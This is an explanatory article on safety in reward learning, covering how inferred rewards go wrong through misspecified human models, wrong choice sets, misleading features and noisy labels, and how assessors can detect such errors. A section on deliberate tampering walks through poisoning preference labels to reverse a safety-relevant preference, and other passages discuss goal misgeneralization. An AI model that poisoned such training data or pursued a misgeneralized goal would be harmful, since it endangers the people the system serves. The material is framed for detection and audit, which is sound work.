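# Safety of systems that act on an inferred reward: how errors in the reward cause harm and how to detect them

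## What it means to infer a reward, and how the inference can be corrupted

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses what people do, or what they say they prefer, to estimate a numerical score, called a reward, for the outcomes of its actions. Training then searches for behaviour that maximises the score. The approach exists because such scores are hard to write by hand. A good driver trades speed against comfort, traffic law and the safety of others, but few drivers could put a number on each, which is why *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as its example. Medical treatment is another possible application. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a reward to the records of patients, some of whom went into shock.

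The true reward is the score that the people concerned would want, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The learning step produces an estimate of it, called the inferred reward. The inference is corrupted when a mistake or tampering makes the estimate wrong in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. A system trained on such an estimate can appear to work well, steering smoothly or adjusting doses precisely, while pursuing the wrong goal.

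### States, policies and regret

The standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. The state is the decision-maker's situation at a given moment. For a commuter driving from home to work, it is her location. An action is a choice open to her there, such as which road to take next, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. A policy $\pi$ specifies her action in every state, or the probability of each action.

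Suppose each leg of the journey has a reward of $-1$ for the time it takes, and arrival adds 10. The town route has two legs, and the second passes a school at opening time, which subtracts another 4 for the danger to children. The ring road has three legs and no school. Later rewards count for less, because a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The return of a journey is the sum of its discounted rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the town route has a return of $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$, and the ring road has a return of $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 9 = 5.39$.

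On real roads the same policy gives different journeys on different days, so its score is an average over the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that it produces. If $r_t$ is the reward earned on step $t$, counting from 0, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for that average, the score is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right]$$

This is the expected return, or expected true reward when $R$ is the true reward. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value:

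$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

The commuter who always drives through town has a regret of 1.89. That number means little alone, because doubling every reward would double it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. With only two routes, always driving through town is the worst policy, so its regret equals the whole gap.

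The discount factor is part of the objective, though it is easy to mistake for a technical setting. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the town route returns 1.5 and the ring road 0.75, so their order reverses although no reward has changed. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in an inferred reward.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that earns a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). People seldom behave optimally, so later methods assume a looser link between reward and behaviour. An assumption about how behaviour depends on reward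 is called a behavioural model.

A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. Write $Q^\star(s,a)$ for the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. The rule is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a'))}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better action. At home the commuter faces values of 5.39 and 3.5. With $\beta = 1$ she takes the ring road on about 87 days in 100; with $\beta = 0.1$, on about 55. An observer who knows $\beta$ can run the calculation backwards and recover the gap of 1.89 from how often she takes the worse road. Her mistakes are informative, but only if the model of her mistakes is right.

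Preference-based reward learning asks for judgements instead of demonstrations. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of behaviour and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data. If $G(\zeta)$ is the return of a clip $\zeta$, the likelihood that the person prefers the first clip is

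$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1))}{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_2))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. As with the Elo ratings of chess players, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The 2017 method adds up the rewards within a clip without discounting. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula.

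The two likelihoods have the same form, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both as one rule for choosing from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Nobody observes that set, so the learning program can get it wrong. For example, a commuter who has never heard of the ring road will drive through town every day. If the program assumes that she knew of both routes, it will infer that she prefers the town route.

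Data described as human may also be only indirectly based on human judgement. A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, too many to label, so *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to judge a limited sample of clips from a simulated robot arm. In the clinical work on shock, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning* sorts records into two groups without having clinicians compare patients. The first group contains expert trajectories and stable patients, and the second contains patients who went into shock. The method fits the reward so that the first group scores higher. A patient who deteriorated despite sound treatment therefore counts as evidence against that treatment, unless the method's weights for individual steps compensate for this.

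### What the data leave open

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and any demonstration fits. Less trivial cases matter more, though some are harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every $J(\pi)$ by $c$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If $\beta$ is unknown, $c$ cannot be inferred from behaviour, because doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities.

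Potential shaping is the other classic case. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for the end of the journey, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second subtracts it, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi(s_0)$ over starting states. If $\Phi$ is 20 on the school street and zero elsewhere, the leg into that street now has a reward of 17 and the leg out of it $-15$, which looks like a strong preference for the school street. The return is still $17 - 0.9 \times 15 = 3.5$.

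Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. They traced some well-known faults in hand-designed rewards to additions that were not potential-based. In the school street example, if the designer keeps the bonus of 18 for entering the street but removes the penalty of 20 for leaving it, the town route has the highest total reward by a wide margin.

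Skalse and Abate show that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other through positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If the person is truly Boltzmann-rational and $\beta$ is known, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the system acts in the environment where the reward was learned.

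In a different environment, the same ambiguity can cause large errors. Suppose a road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, with true rewards of $-1$ and $-3$ respectively. Swapping the two rewards leaves the average at $-2$, so no demonstration on that road would reveal the swap. In a city where the road is jammed nine days in ten, the true average is $-2.8$, but the swapped rewards give $-1.2$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, data with this ambiguity place no limit on the average reward that the inferred function assigns there in the new environment.

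Perfectly optimal demonstrations reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. A commuter who always takes the ring road shows that it is the best route, but not how much worse the alternatives are. Except in trivial environments, such demonstrations don't determine how the remaining policies rank. This is tolerable if training finds the best policy, but risky if training stops short of it, as it often may.

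In theory, comparisons can do better. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise of known strength, determine the reward on every transition that can occur. But the result requires fragments of every length, including single steps compared with empty fragments, and real data sets are finite. If all clips have the same number of steps, a constant added to every step cancels out of every comparison. Subtracting 3 from each leg of the commute, for example, gives the town route a return of $-2.2$ and the ring road $-2.74$. This changes their ranking, but comparisons of equal-length clips could not have revealed the change.

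The simplest harmful error is an omission. If the inferred reward leaves out the school, the town route scores 7.1 against 5.39, so a well-trained policy drives past the school every morning, at a true regret of 1.89. Tampering can have the same effect. Someone who swaps the labels on every pair that compares the town route with the ring road reverses the estimated preference between them. Randomly swapping one label in five would only shrink that preference, given enough data.

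Reading the numbers in a reward function is a poor way to find such errors, since the 17 and $-15$ looked alarming but were harmless, while the missing $-4$ was harmful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a learned reward by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. It warns against treating the reward's raw score as an absolute measure. Skalse and Abate's STARC distance has a related aim, and it ignores the harmless changes and measures the rest.

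An imperfect inferred reward can still be good enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward, as long as that reward is a weighted sum of known features. This may be enough for a buyer who wants a system that drives about as well as the demonstrators did, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the demonstrators valued or plans to use the reward in a new place.

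### Wrong reward, weak optimisation or a different goal

If a car drives past the school at opening time, we can't tell from that alone what went wrong. Perhaps the inferred reward omits the danger to children and the policy maximises that reward faithfully. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective does not capture what people want.

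The reward may instead be right but poorly optimised. Training might have settled on the town route before exploring the ring road enough. Such a policy scores badly even on the reward it was trained with, so its developers can see the problem in their own figures, and more or better training may fix it.

A policy can also learn a different goal even when the reward is right and training succeeds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gives good results in training and bad ones in new situations. In the usual example, an agent playing a game is rewarded only for collecting a coin, but during training the coin is nearly always at the end of the level. The agent learns to run to the end of the level, and the mistake stays invisible until the coin is somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement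 Learning* (2021) links the problem to the ambiguity described above, in which several rewards fit the training situations equally well but diverge outside them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Greater general skill in a vehicle or a treatment planner is therefore not in itself evidence of safety.

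The policy's scores on the inferred reward help to separate the cases. A low score during training points to weak optimisation. A high score in training, followed by skilled behaviour that scores badly on the same reward in new conditions, suggests that the policy learned a different goal. If the policy scores well everywhere and people who examine the outcomes still object, the reward itself is probably wrong. This last check cannot be automated with the inferred reward alone. A system can also have more than one of these faults at once.

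### From human data to harm

A reward is inferred from human data and used to train a policy, so an error in the reward can cause harm through the policy's behaviour once it is deployed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes how preference-based learning produces the reward and the policy in four repeated phases. The current policy produces trajectories, a labeller compares segments of them, an algorithm fits the reward to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning improves the policy against that reward. Because the phases repeat, the policy determines which behaviour the labeller sees next. For example, a policy that avoids a road yields no further evidence about that road.

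The later links depend on conditions outside training. A policy that favours the school street does no harm on a Sunday, but on a weekday the outcome depends on the car's speed, how many children are crossing, and whether an independent braking system or an attentive driver intervenes. An error can therefore be stopped at any link before it causes harm, but the harm from even a small error can add up if the deployed system encounters the affected situation thousands of times a day.

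A setting is safety-critical when a wrong action can kill or injure someone, or cause other grave damage, before anyone has a realistic chance to correct it. This definition does not depend on the size of the reward error. A film recommender and an insulin pump might have the same regret relative to their range, but a viewer can switch off a bad film, whereas an overdose may take effect while the patient sleeps. Regret is also an average over trajectories, so a policy with very low regret can still give an overdose one night.

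## Finding the source of the error: the model of the human, the data and the features

An assessor who suspects that an inferred reward is wrong can check each step that produced it. The first thing to check is the behavioural model, because the same journeys to work imply different rewards under different assumptions about how a commuter decides. The assessor can then check which options the commuter really had, which features and labels the learning program used, and finally whether somebody altered the data on purpose.

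### When people decide differently from the model

Suppose the commuter would discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step if asked on a calm evening, but discounts them by 0.5 on a rushed morning. As before, the 0.5 discount puts the town route ahead, and with $\beta = 1$ she takes the ring road on only about 32 days in 100. A learning program that assumes 0.9 has to adjust something else to fit those choices. If the school penalty is the only unknown, a penalty of 1.07 instead of the true 4 fits her behaviour exactly, and a policy trained on that reward drives past the school every morning.

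Data from the school holidays would expose the mistake, but more data from the same mornings would not, because the wrong model predicts those mornings perfectly. With no children on the street, the impatient commuter takes the town route on about 94 days in 100, while the program's model predicts 85. An assessor can look for situations like the holidays, in which part of the reward is known to change and the competing explanations make different predictions.

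Psychologists have documented many such departures from rational choice, but their effect on reward inference is hard to test with real people, whose true rewards are unknown. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated biased people. They took the standard calculation of an action's value and changed one part of it at a time. Some simulated people discounted future rewards too steeply, some overestimated their control over chance events, some expected good or bad luck, and some felt losses more strongly than gains. A program then inferred each person's reward from short stretches of behaviour. When it assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its estimate could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

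Human bias does less damage when the program models it correctly, and it can even help the program infer the reward. In a simulated merging task with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and that behaviour removed about half of the program's initial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues also found that modelling the right kind of bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even if the program used the wrong strength for that bias. It is therefore worth asking developers which biases they looked for in their demonstrators. Assuming noisy rationality is hard to justify if the demonstrators were tired, hurried or new to the controls.

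### How much damage a small modelling error can do

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two agree. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between its true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$. In the commute example, the only parameter might be the school penalty.

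The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model of the human, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who behaves within that tolerance of the model in every state and for whom the recorded actions are the likeliest ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by raising the probability of actions in an extremely narrow band around each recorded action, but only when her reward is the true one. These bands barely change the overall distribution of her behaviour, but they contain all the data. A real driver is unlikely to favour a steering angle of 3.172 degrees while avoiding 3.173, and Hong and colleagues regard the construction as impractical.

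The encouraging theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant $c > 0$. Roughly, if raising a reward has already made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, and provided that a single reward fits the data best,

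$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, both evaluated at the true reward. The average on the left is over possible data sets, and the average on the right is over the states the person actually visits. The bound is proportional to the model error.

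How useful the bound is depends on $c$. If we treat the commute as a single choice and let the school penalty lie anywhere between 0 and 6, then $c$ is about 0.014 for the impatient commuter and the factor $2/c$ is about 140. Her model error is 0.80, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 113. The actual squared error is 8.6, and the range of penalties already limits it to 16, so the bound holds but adds no information here. It would be informative only if the model error were much smaller.

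The assumption can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound where the assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

Their experiments showed no such collapse. In three small grid worlds, simulated people had to choose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. They either underestimated that chance or discounted future rewards too steeply, and the program, which assumed neither bias, had to infer the value of the goal. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. The same pattern appeared in Lunar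 Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

In a test with human data, 10 people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the flights, trained one policy to imitate them, and treated that policy as the true human policy. They then changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

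This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a vehicle or a treatment planner. Pooling hides differences between the 10 players, and the improving models all lay on a direct line towards the correct answer, which a development team would not have to follow. Every test also inferred a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguities described earlier, such as potential shaping, that produce the most pessimistic results.

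### Why small errors can also be ruinous

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares rewards using the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. It calls a behavioural model robust if small departures from the model can never lead to a large distance between the true reward and the inferred one. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward only slightly changes behaviour. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust in this sense.

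The reason is easy to see when preferences are weak. If all the commuter's rewards are divided by 100 and $\beta$ stays at 1, she takes the ring road on 50.5% of days. If her preferences were exactly reversed, she would take it on 49.5% of days. The two rewards are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, but it would take about 45,000 mornings for her choices to differ from a coin toss by two standard errors. A tiny error in the behavioural model, or ordinary sampling error, could therefore determine which of the two rewards is inferred.

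Excluding rewards with small values does not solve the problem, because a reward can have large values that come almost entirely from potential shaping while the part that affects choices remains tiny.

A wrong discount factor causes problems even when preferences are strong. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a traveller can go from the start to the destination either directly or through a halfway point. Suppose the direct trip has a reward of 1, and the detour has a reward of 0 for its first leg and 2 for its second. A program that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ values the detour at $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If we add 90 to the first leg and subtract 100 from the second, the detour is still worth $90 - 0.9 \times 98 = 1.8$, so the program cannot tell the two rewards apart, whatever behaviour it observes.

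If the traveller's real discount factor is 0.91, the two rewards lead to different choices. The detour is worth 1.82 under the original reward, which is better than the direct trip, but only $90 - 0.91 \times 98 = 0.82$ under the altered one, which is worse. In general, moving an amount $x$ between the legs in this way changes the value of the detour by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)x$, where $\gamma_1$ is the assumed factor and $\gamma_2$ the real one. Even if the two factors are nearly equal, a large enough $x$ reverses the ranking.

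The theorem generalises this to any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning that one gives almost no information about the other. By their own formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the error is somewhat milder than their wording suggests, though still very large.

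The same limit applies if the program is wrong about the dynamics, meaning how likely each outcome of an action is. The swapped rewards on the clear and jammed road were an example. A program that misjudges how often a drug causes a side effect could misread a doctor's prescriptions in this way.

By contrast, an error in the temperature parameter $\beta$ is harmless as long as the person is equally reliable everywhere and the system uses the inferred reward by itself, because the error then only rescales that reward. But if engineers later add a fixed penalty of, say, 5 for hard braking, an error that halves the inferred reward doubles the penalty's relative weight.

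Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate show that no bound exists. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two papers define a large error differently. The commuter's weak preferences and their exact opposite are numerically close but give opposite rankings. In the three-place example, the two rewards are numerically far apart but rank the routes identically at $\gamma = 0.9$. Skalse and Abate argue that only the ranking matters for safety, and they are right when the reward will be used to choose a policy.

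The favourable bound also rests on different assumptions. It requires a single best-fitting reward and strong log-concavity, which together rule out the shaped alternatives that produce the negative results. It also concerns an average over data sets, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether there is any true reward under which the program could go badly wrong. They acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may be too strict. If the true reward is probably simple and the program favours simple rewards, it may never consider an alternative like 90 and $-98$. Limiting the rewards the program may consider can therefore restore some protection, provided the true reward is among them.

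An assessor should choose which result to rely on by looking at the form of the reward. A reward with a few named weights, each confined to a plausible range, is closer to the setting Hong and colleagues studied, so improving the behavioural model should improve the inferred reward. A large neural network that can assign almost any number to any situation is closer to the setting Skalse and Abate studied, so its developers need to show more than that their model of the human is roughly right.

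An assessor can infer the reward again under several plausible discount factors, beliefs and biases, and compare the resulting policies. If the preferred policy changes, the conclusion depends on the assumption as well as the data. The assessor cannot tell from the data alone which assumption is correct. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a reward and a behavioural model from one set of behaviour. The assessor needs other evidence, such as the demonstrators' answers to direct questions or choices whose value to them is already known.

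### Options the person never had

A behavioural model can correctly describe how people choose but be wrong about which options they considered. The commuter who had never heard of the ring road was one example. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives another, in which a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

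An experiment tested such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of paths, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. Each type of mismatch had 24 cases. Regret here was the loss compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so it could be negative if a mistaken assumption helped.

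Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every type of mismatch. The mean regret was also zero when both sets contained the best path and one set lay wholly inside the other, because the harmful and helpful cases cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would choose the same path from either set and each mismatch is as likely as the same mismatch with the two sets swapped.

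The robot's error was dangerous when it wrongly believed that the best path had been available to the person, and she also had options it did not know about. Mean regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included all the person's real options plus a better one. The worst single case reached 24.7. The person's choice can be the best of her own poor options but the worst in the robot's imagined set, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. In one example, a person with only bad paths took the one with slightly less lava, and the robot concluded that she was seeking out both lava and long journeys.

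These sets were mostly random, unlike real limitations. In a further test with a more realistic limitation, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stayed away from both the goal and the lava would have been better. This oversight alone gave the robot a badly wrong belief and a worse policy.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, because this makes the most harmful mismatch less likely. This reduces the harm but does not eliminate it, and it would not help with the commuter who knows only the town route.

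If a person does something the program considered impossible, the error is apparent at once, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then return to a safe default behaviour. Otherwise the recorded choices look normal, and an assessor needs evidence from other sources. For a treatment planner, the assessor could check which drugs the hospital had in stock, which tests had come back before the doctor decided, and whether an intensive-care bed was free. If the pharmacy had run out of a drug, the fact that the doctor did not give it is little evidence of the doctor's preferences.

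### Misleading features, noisy labels and missing information

Even with the right options and a good behavioural model, the program may attach the reward to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks with a hand-written true reward. In these tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

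To produce varied behaviour, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They used the true reward, not human judgement, to label which of two trajectories was better. From 324 trajectories they obtained 52,326 comparisons, fitted a neural network reward to them, and trained a new policy on that reward. In the results below, the labels contain no mistakes and the network's inputs include all the information needed to compute the true reward.

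| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the problem was errors in the reward, not weak optimisation. The test comparisons had not revealed these errors.

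In the feeding task, nearly all recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The network could therefore use the signed difference between spoon and mouth in place of the distance. In front of the face, both improve as the spoon approaches the mouth, but behind the head the signed difference keeps improving while the distance grows. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

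Features irrelevant to the true reward, which Tien and colleagues call distractors, made such mistakes more likely. The reaching robot's network received joint angles and speeds, although the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force used. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost steadily as more were left in. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, because its network had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Deleting irrelevant inputs is therefore worthwhile but insufficient.

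In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, however, the learned reward was roughly correct once the network had at least 7,140 comparisons. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. Scratching was much harder because a successful scratch combines contact, movement and limited force. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing distractors did not solve the problem, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance sharply. For an outcome as complicated as a patient's recovery, a directly measured indicator may help more than additional labels.

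Noisy labels made the problem worse. When a neural network has many inputs and limited data, random labelling mistakes can change which features it relies on as well as weaken the preferences it learns. Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who chose somewhat randomly between close alternatives, gave slightly more weight to the end of a clip, skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The trained policies often became far worse, even though accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. The random labellers got fewer than 3% of pairs wrong in the data sets where this was reported. Enlarging the data set did not fix the problem.

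Some of the usual checks were misleading. Rewards fitted to labels from the random or the skipping labellers matched test comparisons at least as well as those fitted to perfect labels, yet led to much worse policies. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also measured the distance from the true reward with EPIC, which is related to the later STARC distance and depends on the sample of situations chosen. The reward from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one from perfect labels on situations in the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on situations that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a reasonable first check, but it is weak evidence that the reward is right in situations the comparisons don't cover.

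Missing information can be as harmful as irrelevant information. In a separate feeding test, the reward network could see the spoon and the mouth but not the food. It learned to reward a spoon near the mouth, and the robot trained on that reward spilled the food on the way, succeeding in 4% of attempts. When the reward network could also see the food, the robot succeeded in 97%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed that information. Developers who check only that a vehicle's sensors are good enough for driving may miss information that the reward needs about why people preferred one journey to another, which might include a passenger's fear that no sensor records.

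An assessor can look for such errors by building comparisons in which a suspicious feature no longer predicts the real outcome. For the feeding robot, that means testing the network with a spoon behind the head. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each input pushes the reward up or down, help to choose these cases. In the feeding task, the map showed the reward still rising as the spoon passed the mouth, where it should have begun to fall. Refitting the reward without one feature, or without a random part of the labels, shows how much the reward depends on what was removed. To estimate noise, the assessor can collect two independent labels on the same pairs and measure how often labellers disagree. Interviews can reveal what labellers looked at that was missing from the network's inputs.

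All these experiments used simulated robots and artificial labels, so their percentages do not transfer to systems used in hospitals or on roads. They do prove that an inferred reward can score high accuracy on ordinary test comparisons and still produce a dangerous policy, so high accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe.

### Deliberate tampering

The mistakes so far are accidental, and accidental mistakes are usually spread over the data regardless of their effect. An attacker who wants to corrupt the reward can put false labels where they matter most. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 comparisons in a data set compare the town route with the ring road, and labellers preferred the ring road in 17 of them. By reversing eight of those 17 labels, which is 0.8% of the data, the attacker leaves the ring road with nine votes against 11 and reverses the inferred preference.

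This would barely change average accuracy. If the test comparisons come from the same compromised source, the corrupted reward may even score better on them than the correct one. Tien and colleagues simulated 10% random mistakes, but that cannot replace a test of this kind, because random errors do not all push the same preference in the same direction. For a safety argument, developers therefore need to show both an upper limit on the share of false labels and how many labels support each judgement that safety depends on.

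Tampering with demonstrations is harder to notice. An attacker could add journeys through town or delete most of the journeys by the ring road. The learning program would then infer that the driver dislikes the ring road, because she seldom takes it in the data. Deletion leaves only genuine records, so inspecting them one by one would find nothing. Comparing the number of journeys in the data with an independent count, such as the vehicle's own trip log, would reveal the missing journeys.

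The proof of Hong and colleagues' adversarial theorem leaves the data alone and alters the imagined person who produced them. The theorem therefore does not show that an almost invisible change to the data is always enough, or how many records an attacker would need to change. That number depends on how the data are distributed. Developers can estimate it by trying the attack on a copy of their own data, reversing the most influential labels first, refitting the reward, and noting when the preferred policy changes.

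Independent relabelling is the most direct way to look for tampering that has already happened. If trusted labellers recheck 100 of the 1,000 comparisons at random, they have about a 43% chance of drawing none of the eight false labels. Rechecking all 20 comparisons of the two routes makes the tampering easier to detect. If nobody had tampered with the data and each labeller favoured the ring road 87% of the time, about five of the 20 new labels would differ from the old ones. After the attack, about 11 would. A small random audit gives a fair estimate of overall label quality, but the rare comparisons that bear on serious harm need to be checked in full.

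If the developers also record who supplied each label or demonstration, and when, they can refit the reward without one labeller, contractor or site at a time. If the policy's treatment of the school street depends on a single source, that source is worth checking. Having several people with different employers and interfaces label each safety-critical pair makes it harder for one person to decide the result.

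However, labellers can disagree even when nobody is attacking the system. A labeller who lives beside the school may be the only one who marks down the town route, and software that discards outliers would remove the judgement most needed to get the reward right. Before deleting a suspicious group of labels, somebody should ask the people who gave them why they did so.

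## Tracing a reward error into the behaviour of the trained policy

An error in the inferred reward does harm only if it changes what the trained policy does. Leaving out the school penalty sent the car through town every morning, whereas potential shaping of 20 on the school street did not change the car's behaviour. The amount of harm depends on how often the policy encounters the affected situations and how strongly training pushes it towards them.

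### A bound that rarely applies

Suppose the inferred reward $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every transition, and write $\hat J$ for the expected return calculated with $\hat R$. Any policy then collects an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on its first step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ on its second, and so on. These errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so $\hat J$ and $J$ can never differ by more than that. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the inferred one. Then

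$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat J(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

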